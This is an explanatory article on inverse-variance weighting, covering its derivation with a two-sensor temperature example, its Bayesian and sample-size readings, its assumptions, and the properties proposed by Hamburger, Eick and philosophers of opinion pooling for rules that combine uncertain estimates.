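# Inverse-variance weighting: how to combine estimates of unequal certainty

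## What does weighting by inverse variance do, and why is it the usual choice?

Inverse-variance weighting averages several estimates of the same quantity when some are more certain than others. Each estimate gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, which is the square of its uncertainty. An instrument that typically errs by 1 degree therefore counts four times as much as one that typically errs by 2 degrees, and nine times as much as one that typically errs by 3. The method also gives the uncertainty of the average, which is smaller than that of any single estimate.

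Medical researchers use the method to pool clinical trials. Larger trials, whose results scatter less, get more weight, and most software for pooling trials performs the calculation (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, 2026). In physics the practice is about a century old. Cowan (2025), in *Errors on Errors*, presents Raymond Birge's 1929 averages of the physical constants as the forerunner of the Particle Data Group, which compiles the measured properties of particles. In the group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the editors still start from these weights when several experiments have measured the same mass or lifetime. Physicists calibrating KAGRA, a gravitational-wave detector in Japan, average their repeated readings in the same way (*Characterization of integrating-sphere systematic effects for photon calibration*, 2026). Engineers use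 the rule in the Kalman filter, a 1960 procedure that keeps a running estimate of, say, a spacecraft's position and corrects it with each new measurement.

### A temperature and two sensors

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, explain the rule with the temperature of a processor core. Suppose the core's true but unknown temperature is 60 °C. Two sensors of different design measure it, and the fine sensor reads 61 °C while the coarse sensor reads 58 °C.

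The *error* of a reading is the reading minus the true value, so the fine sensor is off by +1 this time and the coarse sensor by −2. A sensor's *bias* is its average error over many repeated measurements, which is zero if its errors above and below the true value cancel out. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is in degrees rather than squared degrees. If the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of their average.

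As Pei and colleagues point out, averaging many readings from one sensor reduces the random scatter but not the bias. For example, a sensor that sits too close to the fan will keep reading low. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, state that the expected squared error of an estimate equals its variance plus the square of its bias. An unbiased sensor's expected squared error therefore equals its variance, so variance can measure how good the sensor is.

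Two sensors have *independent* errors when knowing the error of one doesn't help you predict anything about the error of the other. The arithmetic only requires the errors to be *uncorrelated*, a slightly weaker condition, which means that when one sensor errs high, the other is on average neither high nor low.

All of this applies to an expert or a clinical trial as well as a sensor. Each is a *source* that supplies a value and a *stated uncertainty*, which is the standard deviation that the expert, experimenter or manufacturer attaches to the value. The stated uncertainty may be wrong. The *precision* is one divided by the variance. If the fine sensor has a standard deviation of 1 °C, its precision is 1, and if the coarse sensor has a standard deviation of 2 °C, its precision is 0.25.

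Write x₁, x₂, … for the values and σ₁, σ₂, … for the stated uncertainties. The rule is then:

combined value = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂² + …) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

variance of the combined value = 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

For the two sensors, the combined value is (1 × 61 + 0.25 × 58) ÷ 1.25 = 60.4 °C. The fine sensor has 80% of the weight and the coarse sensor 20%. The variance of the combined value is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so its uncertainty is √0.8, or about 0.89 °C.

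The combined value happens to be nearer the truth than either reading. If the fine sensor had read exactly 60, the true value, mixing in the coarse reading would have made the estimate worse. Combining the readings improves accuracy on average over many such measurements, but nobody can tell from the readings when it will fail to. The formula for the variance also doesn't use the readings themselves, so readings of 61 and 40 would give the same 0.8. This becomes a serious problem when sources disagree badly.

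### Why these weights and no others

A weighted average of the two readings puts weight α on the coarse sensor and 1 − α on the fine sensor. The weights have to add up to one. Otherwise two sensors that both read 60 would combine to something other than 60, and the average would be biased even if neither sensor was. When the weights do add up to one, the average of two unbiased readings is unbiased for any α, so α affects only the variance.

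For uncorrelated errors, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

V(α) = (1 − α)²σ₁² + α²σ₂²

Here σ₁ belongs to the fine sensor and σ₂ to the coarse one. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − α)σ₁² + 2ασ₂² = 0, and hence

α = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The second derivative, 2(σ₁² + σ₂²), is positive, so this is a minimum. Dividing top and bottom by σ₁²σ₂² turns α into (1/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), the coarse sensor's share of the total precision. Substituting this value into V(α) gives the variance stated above, 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which completes the proof for two sources.

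The size of the gain is easier to see with numbers. For standard deviations of 1 and 2 the choices compare as follows.

| How the weights are set | Weight on the coarse sensor | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine sensor alone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inverse variance | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Inverse standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Equal weighting | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Coarse sensor alone | 1 | 4.00 |

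Equal weighting does worse here than discarding the coarse sensor, but discarding it is also a mistake. Pei and colleagues call this the surprising part, since most people's instinct is to trust the better instrument and ignore the other. Any weight on the coarse sensor between 0 and 0.4 gives a lower variance than the fine sensor alone. The variance also changes little near its minimum. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 both give 0.85.

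The same argument applies to more than two sources. Moving a small amount of weight from one source to another changes the combined variance in proportion to the difference between the two sources' products of weight and variance. At the minimum, no such shift can reduce the combined variance, so this product must be the same for every source, which makes the weights proportional to 1/σ². The combined precision is the sum of the individual precisions.

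Because precisions add, estimates can be combined one at a time. Suppose another coarse sensor reads 61, with a standard deviation of 2. Combining it with the earlier result (60.4, precision 1.25) gives (1.25 × 60.4 + 0.25 × 61) ÷ 1.5 = 60.5, with a variance of about 0.67. Combining the three raw readings at once gives exactly the same numbers. Only the running value and its precision need to be stored, which is a large part of the rule's appeal to engineers with little memory to spare.

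The general result is called the Gauss–Markov theorem. It concerns *least squares*, the method of choosing the value that minimises the sum of squared distances to the readings. If the errors average zero, have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the least-squares estimate has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates that are linear in the readings. In 1935 Alexander Aitken extended the theorem to unequal variances by dividing each squared distance by the variance of its reading before adding them up. The value that minimises this sum is the inverse-variance average.

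The theorem does not require normal errors, and Pei and colleagues call it a common misconception that the Kalman filter does. It does apply only to linear, unbiased estimates. A linear estimate is a weighted sum with weights fixed in advance, which excludes the median. Cowan and Lista describe the median as generally more robust because it is insensitive to the tails of the error distribution. If errors are normal, no unbiased estimate, linear or not, has a smaller variance than the inverse-variance weighted average. Requiring an unbiased estimate excludes rules such as "always answer 60", which has no variance but is badly wrong when the core is at 75. It also excludes some sensible rules that accept a little bias for a larger cut in variance.

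### Weight as sample size

Counting readings is a simpler way to arrive at the same weights. The mean of n independent readings, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. Taking four times as many readings cuts the variance to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half.

Suppose the fine sensor is a coarse sensor that takes four readings and displays their mean. Each reading has variance 4, so the mean of four has variance 1, as before. Someone with the raw data would average all five readings, four with a mean of 61 and one of 58, to get (4 × 61 + 58) ÷ 5 = 60.4, with variance 4/5 = 0.8. The inverse-variance formula gave the same results. Weighting by inverse variance treats each source's value as if it were the mean of a sample, and gives every reading in all the samples equal weight.

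*Combining Uncertain Estimates* (Hamburger, 2013) uses this analogy to build a rule for expert systems, programs that need a value for some parameter and may have only conflicting opinions about it. In its example, two sources have standard deviations in the ratio 1 to 2, so their sample sizes are in the ratio 4 to 1. The more certain source gives 0 and the less certain source gives 1. The combined value is 0.2, which is one quarter as far from the more certain value as from the less certain one. The paper also gives the ten properties by which such rules can be judged.

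These samples are imaginary, and Hamburger calls the technique "virtual sampling". The source with the lowest variance gets a sample size of 1, and every other source gets that lowest variance divided by its own. In the example the sizes are 1 and ¼. Hamburger admits that a quarter of a reading is odd, but the formulas still work, and only the ratio of the sizes affects the combined value. With uncertainties of exactly 1 and 2, the standard formula gives the combined value a variance of 1 ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.8. Hamburger's own formula for the combined uncertainty gives a somewhat higher result because it adds a term for the disagreement between the two values.

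The virtual sample size restates the precision. It matches the actual number of readings or patients behind an estimate only when individual readings vary equally in every source. When they don't, weighting by actual sample size gives a different answer from weighting by precision.

### The Bayesian reading

In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution describes what someone believes about the unknown quantity, and data turn a *prior* distribution into a *posterior* one. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, and the prior is flat, favouring no value over another. Cowan and Lista note that with a flat prior the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each candidate value. Each reading contributes to the likelihood a bell curve centred on its own value. Multiplying bell curves adds their exponents, which gives another bell curve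 whose centre is the inverse-variance average and whose precision is the sum of the precisions. A normal informative prior multiplies in one more bell curve, so it acts exactly like one more source. If records from identical machines suggest 58 °C with a standard deviation of 2, that belief has precision 0.25 and moves the two-sensor estimate from 60.4 to 60.0. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the Kalman filter's update as a weighted average of two such sources, the prediction from the previous step and the new measurement.

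The Bayesian argument needs stronger assumptions than the proof by variances, because it uses the whole shape of the error distribution. Grilo (2022), in *When should the inverse-variance method be applied to distributions?*, asked on a forum whether the formula still works for two forecasts that are not normal. The reply was that the formula relies directly on the product of normal distributions, and that Bayes' rule gives the posterior in any case, with or without a neat formula. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI methods in physics, describes the inverse-variance formula as suited to independent measurements with roughly normal uncertainties, and the full likelihood as preferable in general. A flat prior also depends on the choice of quantity. Cowan and Lista point out that a prior that is flat in one quantity is not flat in, say, its square, so two analysts who both claim ignorance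 can reach different posteriors.

### What the rule takes for granted

The case for inverse-variance weighting depends on four assumptions: the errors are independent, no source is biased, the stated uncertainties are correct, and all the sources measure the same true value. Real sources violate each of these fairly often, and the damage depends on which one is violated.

Inverse-variance weighting does not correct for bias. If the fine sensor reads 1 °C too high on average, the combined value is 0.8 °C too high on average, and the combined uncertainty does not reflect this error. Adding more sources helps only if their biases happen to be in different directions.

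The proof assumes independent errors, so it omits the covariance term from the variance. When errors are correlated, the best weights depend on the correlations as well as the variances. In their course notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive the inverse-variance rule for experts' forecasts but call it a bit too aggressive in practice, mainly because most errors are not independent. They lean towards weights closer to 1/σ, but acknowledge that this may be wrong, since under some assumptions dependent errors call for even more weight on the most certain forecast.

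The assumption that medical reviewers argue about most is that there is one common true value, since trials in different hospitals may differ in their patients, doses and follow-up. Deeks and colleagues call this the "fixed-effect" or "common-effect" assumption. The weighted average has the smallest possible variance even without it, and Pei and colleagues remark that their two-source proof holds even if the two distributions have different means. But if the true effects differ, it is unclear what the average represents, because the weights, which mostly reflect the size of the trials, determine which mixture of effects the reviewer reports.

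The method also depends on the stated uncertainties, which Cowan says are often poorly known. If every source understates its uncertainty by the same factor, the weights do not change and the combined value is still the best available, but the combined uncertainty is too small by that factor. If only one source understates its uncertainty, the weights are wrong too. For example, if the fine sensor's true standard deviation is 3 °C instead of the stated 1 °C, the average stays unbiased, but its variance is 0.64 × 9 + 0.04 × 4 = 5.92, not the 0.8 that the formula gives.

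A subtler failure occurs when the stated uncertainty depends on the value itself. Physicists who count particles often use the count as the estimate of its own variance, and Cowan and Lista warn that this estimates the variance poorly when counts are small. Two runs of equal length that record 8 and 12 particles would then get weights of 1/8 and 1/12, for a combined value of 9.6. The plain average, 10, is the better answer. The first run gets more weight only because its count was lower, and weighting this way consistently biases the combined value low.

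## What properties should a rule for combining estimates have?

The proof that inverse-variance weights are best assumes that errors average zero and are uncorrelated, and that the stated uncertainties are right. People who built expert systems in the 1980s could seldom be sure of any of these assumptions. The systems stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, for instance for diagnosing infections or finding mineral deposits, and several rules could produce different values for the same parameter. The uncertainty attached to each value was often just the specialist's impression, not based on any record of past errors.

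According to Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, most AI researchers at the time thought that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic problems. Those who disagreed felt that the field was not giving them a fair hearing, so they started their own conference. It first met in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985 (Kanal and Lemmer, 2013, *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)*). The ten properties come from a paper in those proceedings by Hamburger (1985), *Representing, Combining and Using Uncertain Estimates*, which went online in 2013 as *Combining Uncertain Estimates*. *Consensus Rules*, by Berenstein and Kanal (1985), from the same conference, surveys the limits on what any procedure for merging experts' probabilities can achieve.

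Hamburger starts from the properties a sensible combining rule should have, then looks for a rule that has them. A combining rule consists of two functions, one for the combined value and one for the combined uncertainty. Six of the ten properties concern the value and four concern the uncertainty. Any weighted average with monotone weights (positive weights that fall towards zero as a source's uncertainty grows) has all six value properties.

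### Six properties of the combined value

*Range* means that the combined value is never below the lowest estimate or above the highest. The two temperature sensors' readings of 61 °C and 58 °C may combine to 60.4 °C but not to 63 °C. Since 63 °C is further from both readings than 61 °C is, neither reading supports it over 61 °C.

*Monotonicity* means that when one source's value rises and nothing else changes, the combined value does not fall. If the coarse sensor reads 59 instead of 58, inverse-variance weighting moves the combined value from 60.4 to 60.6. A common way of handling outliers lacks this property. Suppose a technician averages three readings after discarding any that is more than 4 °C from the middle one. Readings of 60, 61 and 65 average 62. If the highest reading rises to 66, the technician discards it, and the average drops to 60.5.

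*Symmetry* means that sources with the same stated uncertainty have the same influence. If both sensors had a standard deviation of 2 °C, the combined value would be 59.5 °C whichever one read 61 °C. The rule uses only a value and an uncertainty from each source, so nothing justifies favouring one of two equally uncertain sources.

*Certainty* means that a more certain source has more influence. If the coarse sensor's standard deviation shrinks from 2 °C to 1 °C, the combined value moves towards that sensor's reading of 58 °C, from 60.4 °C to 59.5 °C. With a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the combined value is 58.6 °C. If the sensor had no uncertainty, it would take all the weight and the combined value would be 58 °C.

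*Ignorance* is the opposite extreme, where a wholly uncertain source should have no effect on the combined value. A standard deviation has no maximum, so no number can represent complete uncertainty, and the property has to be stated as a limit. As a source's uncertainty grows without bound, the combined value must approach what it would have been without that source.

Suppose the fine sensor reads 61 °C with a standard deviation of 1, and someone who has never seen the machine guesses 0 °C. If the guess has a standard deviation of 10, the combined value is 60.4. With 100 it is 60.994, and with 1,000 it differs from 61 by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. For any fixed guess, the combined value approaches the sensor reading as the guess's standard deviation grows, though the guess never loses its influence completely. A guess further from 61 needs a larger standard deviation to become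 harmless. For example, a guess of a million degrees with a standard deviation of 100 would still raise the combined value to about 161 °C.

*Continuity* means that a small change in a source's value or uncertainty changes the combined value only slightly. The technician's method lacks this too, since the average jumps by about 1.5 °C when a reading rises from just under 65 to just over it. Stated uncertainties are rough, so it is hard to defend a result that changes a lot depending on whether an expert said "about 2" or "about 2.1".

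The continuity and certainty requirements conflict when two sources disagree and both have zero uncertainty. If two sources give estimates of 0 and 1, with standard deviations in the ratio 1 to 2, the combined estimate is 0.2 however small the standard deviations are. If the ratio is reversed, it is 0.8. The combined estimate therefore has no single limit as both standard deviations go to zero. A programmer has to choose an answer for when both are zero, but no choice makes the rule continuous there.

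### Four properties of the combined uncertainty

The *composition* property links the combined uncertainty to the uncertainties of the sources. Under the standard formula, in which precisions add, the combined estimate becomes less certain whenever any source does. Requiring this would be wrong for any rule that also takes disagreement between sources into account.

If two sensors read 60 °C and 70 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, they contradict each other, so a cautious user would attach a large uncertainty to the combined value. If the maker of the second sensor then admits that its standard deviation is 10 °C, the readings no longer conflict, because a sensor that poor could easily read 70 °C when the truth is 60 °C. The user should now be more confident than before, although one source has become less certain. Hamburger's own rule, which adds a term for disagreement, cuts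 the combined uncertainty from 3.6 °C to 1.4 °C.

Hamburger therefore attaches conditions. The combined uncertainty must rise when the "central components", the sources nearest the combined value, become less certain while the sources' values and the combined value stay the same. For example, if sources reading 50, 60 and 70 start with equal uncertainties and the middle one becomes less certain, the combined value stays at 60 and the combined uncertainty should rise. The restriction to central sources is needed because the combined value also stays at 60 if the sources at 50 and 70 become much less certain by the same amount. In that case their disagreement matters less, and the combined uncertainty can reasonably fall.

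*Support* means that uncertainty falls as agreeing sources accumulate. If one sensor reads 60 with a standard deviation of 2, four such sensors that all read 60 bring the standard deviation down to 1. Hamburger doubted this property for cases where the quantity itself is imprecise. Suppose ten residents all say that the walk from the station takes 15 minutes, give or take 5, because some people walk faster than others. The standard formula would cut the uncertainty to about 1.6 minutes, but walking times still vary by the same amount however many residents agree. Support is reasonable only when the stated uncertainty measures how little a source knows about one fixed number.

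Under the *resolution* property, the combined uncertainty should fall if the sources' values move closer together and their uncertainties stay the same. The standard formula lacks this property because its variance does not depend on the sources' values. So the usual inverse-variance calculation of value and uncertainty does not have all ten properties, although its weights have the six that concern the value.

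The last property is *sufficiency*, and Hamburger leaves it to the reader to prove that virtual sampling has it. The name most naturally means that, with enough sources, the combined uncertainty can become as small as anyone likes. A hundred agreeing sources, each with a standard deviation of 10, give an uncertainty of 1, and ten thousand give 0.1. This is a stronger requirement than support. A rule that returned uncertainties of 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on as agreeing sources arrived would have support but would never get below 1. Whether such a floor is a defect depends on the sources, because if ten thousand thermometers share a calibration error, averaging them doesn't remove it.

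### Eick's requirements for probability intervals

Christoph Eick drew up a shorter list for a related problem, in which the sources estimate the probability that a statement is true. *Uncertainty Management for Fuzzy Decision Support Systems* (Eick, 2013) cites work up to 1988 and belongs to the same period of expert systems. In its example, a well-tested rule gives a decision an 80% chance of being correct, and a vague rule of thumb gives it 20%. Eick judges that the combined probability should be about 75%, since the first rule is much more reliable. A system that stores only a single probability for each rule cannot calculate this because it does not record reliability. Such systems also handle ignorance poorly, since most represent "unknown" as 0.5. A program that averaged a well-founded 0.9 with an unknown would get 0.7.

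Eick instead represents each opinion as an interval [a, b], meaning that the probability is at least a and at most b. The width of the interval, b − a, is its uncertainty, and the midpoint serves as the best single value. A good combining function should then meet these requirements:

1. More certain clues get more weight. The intervals [0.5, 0.9] and [0.40, 0.41] should combine to something with a midpoint close to 0.41, because the second interval is 40 times narrower.
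2. Very uncertain evidence has little or no effect, and combining any interval with [0, 1] returns that interval unchanged.
3. More clues give more certainty, and new evidence never increases the uncertainty.
4. The order in which the clues arrive makes no difference.
5. Certainty is final. Once an interval has shrunk to a single point, a further interval that still has some width changes nothing.
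6. Clues from different evidence and clues from the same evidence call for different treatment.

The last requirement has two parts, which Eick illustrates with medical tests. If two tests use the same electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and one returns 70–80% and the other 80–90%, the sensible conclusion is about 80%, a compromise between two readings of the same data. If instead one result comes from the electrocardiogram and the other from blood cultures, Eick puts the answer much higher, at perhaps 98%, because two separate kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Eick concludes that a system needs at least two combining functions, one for each situation.

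Several of these requirements match Hamburger's. More weight for certain clues corresponds to certainty, and the gain from extra clues corresponds to support. The harmlessness of [0, 1] corresponds to ignorance, but Eick can state it exactly rather than as a limit, because an interval of probabilities cannot be wider than 1. Eick's version also keeps both the midpoint and the width of the interval unchanged. Hamburger's ignorance property covers only the combined value, so a rule can satisfy it and still count a wholly uncertain source as extra evidence, reporting a smaller uncertainty. *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information* (2022) also includes the idea that an uninformative source should change nothing, as "insensitivity to vacuous information", in a set of principles for fusing information of many kinds.

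The most important omission from Hamburger's list is a requirement that the order in which estimates are combined not affect the result. Eick argues that if order mattered, the same evidence could lead to different conclusions, and that if it doesn't, a program needs to store only the current interval rather than every earlier one. Inverse-variance weighting meets this requirement because precisions add.

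A rule can have Hamburger's ten properties and still give results that depend on the order in which sources are combined. Suppose three sources have values of 0, 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and Hamburger's rule combines two of them, then combines the result with the third. Starting with 0 and 10 gives a final value of 5, but starting with 0 and 5 gives 8.4. The disagreement between the first two sources raises the uncertainty of their combined value, so the last source outweighs it. Combining all three at once gives 5, so anyone who uses this rule has to keep all the original estimates. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner raises the same problem for people who adjust their opinion towards each person who disagrees with them, one at a time. Someone who starts at 60 and splits the difference with 61 and then with 58 ends at 59.25, but the opposite order gives 60.

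Eick's list has no property like resolution. It instead requires that new evidence never increase the uncertainty. If one clue gives [0, 0.1] and another gives [0.9, 1], the combined interval can be no wider than 0.1, even though the clues contradict each other. Hamburger's rule breaks this requirement whenever a new source disagrees badly enough with the earlier ones. Which requirement is sensible depends on why the sources disagree. If their stated uncertainties are right, the contradiction is due to chance and the new evidence still helps. If the contradiction suggests that a stated uncertainty is wrong, the user has learned that the earlier confidence was misplaced.

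Eick's list also omits the range property, which is incompatible with its requirement about different evidence. When the intervals [0.9, 1] and [0.8, 1], whose midpoints are 0.95 and 0.9, come from separate evidence, Eick wants them to combine to a midpoint above 0.95.

### Intuitions to test against cases

Each of these properties is a judgement about how a good rule behaves, and mathematics can only settle which rules have which properties. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) describe choosing requirements and then finding which rules satisfy them as the axiomatic method, and list three possible outcomes. Exactly one rule, or one family of rules, may satisfy the requirements. Several different kinds may satisfy them, in which case more requirements are needed to choose between them. Or none may, in which case at least one requirement must be dropped.

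Hamburger claims that one rule has all ten properties. If so, the properties are compatible, but other rules may have them too. Eick did not find a function that meets all six requirements. Functions that meet four or five are easy to find, but changing a function to meet the last requirement usually breaks another. In *Opinion Pooling*, the philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew call their own axioms for merging probabilities "more of an extensive wish list than a coherent set of desiderata".

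Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider someone who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then reads a column by an equally well-informed writer who puts the chance at 80%. They assume that the combining rule is monotonic, continuous and symmetric, and that it combines two opinions of 50% into 50%. They also require that the order in which the reader consults several columnists makes no difference when the reader adjusts related opinions by a standard method called Jeffrey conditionalization. Only one rule meets all these conditions. It multiplies the two probabilities that the candidate wins (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), does the same for the probabilities of losing (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 60%.

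The same rule combines 80% and 80% into 94%, so anyone who accepts those five properties for probabilities must give up the range property. Pettigrew and Weisberg do not claim that the properties always hold. Order should matter, for example, if one pundit takes offence at being consulted second and gives a wild answer. Symmetry fails whenever one person knows more than the other. Hamburger's version partly avoids that exception because a difference in knowledge can show up in the stated uncertainty.

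Elkin and Pettigrew recount an apparent counterexample to Range from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug, then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Range would require a combined figure between 96% and 97%, yet the colleague's agreement seems to be a reason for more confidence. Dietrich and List trace such cases to private information. If everyone has seen the same evidence and reached the same probability, the group has no reason to depart from it. But if each person reached 90% from a much lower starting point on separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%.

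Elkin and Pettigrew state their axioms only for probabilities, but range can also fail for estimates of quantities such as temperature. Suppose two engineers both know from the same records that a processor core usually runs at 50 °C, with a standard deviation of 2. Each takes a separate reading of 60, also with a standard deviation of 2, and reports the average of the records and the reading, 55. Range requires the combined value to be 55. Someone who had the records and both readings would average 50, 60 and 60 and get 56.7. Averaging the two reports gives a lower value because it counts the records twice. Range is sound for raw readings, but it can fail for estimates that already include shared background knowledge.

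*Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Models* (2013) describes a 1989 experiment by Shultz and colleagues on how people combine certainties. Participants learned two rules that led to the same conclusion, saw evidence of varying certainty for each rule, and rated how certain the conclusion was. The researchers compared these ratings with five formulas. The formula in MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis, and a variant by David Heckerman fit equally well, and both fit better than the mean, maximum or minimum of the two certainties. Heckerman's formula adds the two certainties and divides by one plus their product, so two clues of 0.5 each give 0.8, more than either clue alone. Heckerman had shown that both formulas are valid probability calculations if the clues are independent given the conclusion and the rules form a tree. The participants' way of combining clues therefore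 suits an electrocardiogram and a blood culture, but it would make them overconfident if both clues were readings of the same electrocardiogram.

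## Which weights give a sound combined value, and what singles out inverse variance?

Any weighted average with monotone weights has the six properties of the combined value. Hamburger states this without proof, but the proof is short and covers many weight functions besides inverse variance.

### From falling weights to the six properties

Let w(σ) be the weight of a source whose stated uncertainty is σ. The same function applies to every source. It is always positive, falls as σ rises and approaches zero as σ grows without limit. With W for the sum of the weights, the combined value is

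m = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) ÷ W

For *range*, call the lowest value L. The distance from L up to the combined value is

m − L = [w₁(x₁ − L) + w₂(x₂ − L) + …] ÷ W

No term on the right is negative, so m cannot be less than L. The same argument shows that m cannot be greater than the highest value.

For *monotonicity*, raise x₁ by some amount d. The combined value rises by (w₁/W) × d, which is positive because w₁ is.

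*Symmetry* holds because the same function converts uncertainty to weight for every source. Two sources with the same uncertainty get the same weight, so their weighted average is the midpoint of their estimates. A rule that doubled the weight of a favourite expert would lack symmetry but keep the other five properties.

*Certainty* takes a little algebra. When source 1 becomes more certain, its weight grows by some amount δ. The weighted sum was W × m and is now W × m + δx₁, and the total weight is now W + δ. Subtracting the old combined value from the new one gives

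shift = [δ ÷ (W + δ)] × (x₁ − m)

The fraction in front lies between 0 and 1, so the combined value moves towards x₁ by a fixed share of the distance between them and never overshoots. If x₁ already equals the combined value, making that source more certain leaves the combined value unchanged. When the coarse temperature sensor's standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, δ is 0.75, W is 1.25 and the fraction is 0.375, so the combined value moves from 60.4 to 59.5.

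*Ignorance* follows from the same formula, because adding a source is the same as raising its weight from zero to w. If the existing weights sum to W, the average shifts by w ÷ (W + w) times the distance from the old average to the new value. For any fixed value, however far away, this shift goes to zero as w does.

Medical statisticians use this limit routinely. Some trials of corticosteroids for COVID-19 reported results only for patients on mechanical ventilators, yet reviewers wanted to analyse ventilated and other patients side by side. *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2025) treats the missing group's estimate as having an infinite standard error, so its weight is zero and the value entered for it makes no difference. Where software needs a finite number, the paper uses a neutral value with a standard error of 100. Treatment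 effects on its scale are mostly smaller than 2, so this placeholder has practically no influence.

*Continuity* requires a weight function without jumps, a condition Hamburger does not mention. The combined value is one sum divided by another, so it changes smoothly as long as the weights do and their total is neither zero nor infinite. A weight function can always decrease as σ grows and still jump. Suppose a program uses 1/σ² but halves the weight of any source with a standard deviation above 2. If the coarse sensor's standard deviation rises from 2 to just over 2, the combined value jumps from 60.4 to about 60.7. If the weight function has no jumps, the only remaining problem is the infinite weight when σ is zero.

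### How much the properties leave open

The plain average fails only the certainty and ignorance tests, because it ignores σ. Many other functions pass all six tests. The table compares several on the two temperature sensors, which read 61 °C and 58 °C with standard deviations of 1 °C and 2 °C. The fourth column gives the variance of the average, and the last column gives the variance when the coarse sensor's standard deviation is 10 °C instead of 2 °C.

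| Weight | Coarse sensor's share | Combined value (°C) | Variance, uncertainties 1 and 2 | Variance, uncertainties 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/σ² | 0.20 | 60.4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| e^(−σ) | 0.27 | 60.2 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1/(1 + σ²) | 0.29 | 60.1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1/σ³ | 0.11 | 60.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1/σ | 0.33 | 60.0 | 0.89 | 1.65 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 59.5 | 1.25 | 25.25 |

An early form of 1/σ weighting appears in a work by the English mathematician Roger Cotes, published in 1722. To combine several observations of one object's position, Cotes proposed placing at each observed position a weight inversely proportional to the possible size of its error, and taking the centre of gravity as the most probable place. He gave no justification or worked example.

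When errors are independent, weighting by 1/σ has a weakness that Hamburger's ignorance property does not rule out. The fine sensor alone has a variance of 1. Adding a source with a standard deviation of 10 raises the variance to 1.65, and a worse source in its place brings it closer to 2. The variance rises even though the bad source's weight goes to zero, because its errors grow as fast as its weight shrinks. A source with a standard deviation of 1,000 typically misses by about 1,000, so with a weight of 1/1,000 its weighted error is still about 1.

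Hamburger's property holds the source's value fixed while its uncertainty rises. That suits a person who guesses 0 °C and then admits to knowing nothing, but not an instrument whose readings scatter as widely as its stated uncertainty implies. The error that such an instrument adds to the combined value goes to zero as σ grows only if its weight falls faster than 1/σ. Under Cotes's rule, which uses weights proportional to 1/σ, a second source improves on the better one alone only if its standard deviation is less than about 2.4 times as large.

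This stricter version of ignorance rules out 1/σ, but the first four rows of the table all satisfy it. Minimum variance does distinguish them, because inverse-variance weights give the lowest variance of any weighted average of unbiased, uncorrelated readings. Anyone who cares only about the expected squared error of one combined value therefore has no reason to use another function. The difference can be small, though. With uncertainties of 1 and 2, weights of e^(−σ) give a variance only 3% higher.

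People sometimes give up that margin for another property. In the corticosteroid trials, treatment cut the odds of death to 0.79 times the untreated odds among ventilated patients and to 0.41 times among the others. Panaro and colleagues take the ratio of these two averages, 1.96, as one measure of how much the benefit differs between the groups. A reviewer can instead calculate the ratio within each trial that has both groups and average those ratios, which gives 3.86. All of these averages use inverse-variance weights, but the two results differ because a trial with many ventilated patients and few others counts heavily in one average and lightly in another.

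Panaro and colleagues propose using one set of weights for all three calculations, which forces the two ratios to agree. No single set can minimise all three variances, so at least one estimate usually becomes less precise. Some versions of the method also give zero weight to trials with only one group of patients, and those trials had 1,282 of the 1,703 participants. Panaro and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a principle for comparisons between groups, not as a better estimator in general.

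### Reuse, units and the square root of two

Inverse variance also follows from three requirements that never mention the best possible average.

Suppose a laboratory combines sources A and B and publishes the result as a value with an uncertainty s. Somebody else later combines this result with source C, treating it like any other source. The outcome ought to be the same as if that person had combined A, B and C directly. In the direct calculation, C's share of the weight is w_C ÷ (w_A + w_B + w_C). In the two-step calculation it is w_C ÷ (w(s) + w_C). The two agree for every possible value of C only if

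w(s) = w_A + w_B

The published result must therefore carry the sum of its sources' weights. Porter (2008), in *Averaging Results with Theory Uncertainties*, states the same condition for measurements in particle physics. Laplace had already used Cotes's comparison with a centre of gravity in *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à la philosophie naturelle* (1816) to show that the total weight of several sets of observations is the sum of their separate weights. He wanted scientists to write the weight beside every published result, which would let later readers combine the results.

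The condition does not determine which function to use. With weights of 1/σ, uncertainties of 1 and 2 have weights of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, so s would be 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. A laboratory using this rule would get the same answer whatever order it combined the estimates in. But it would understate the uncertainty, because the true standard deviation of that average is √0.89, or 0.94.

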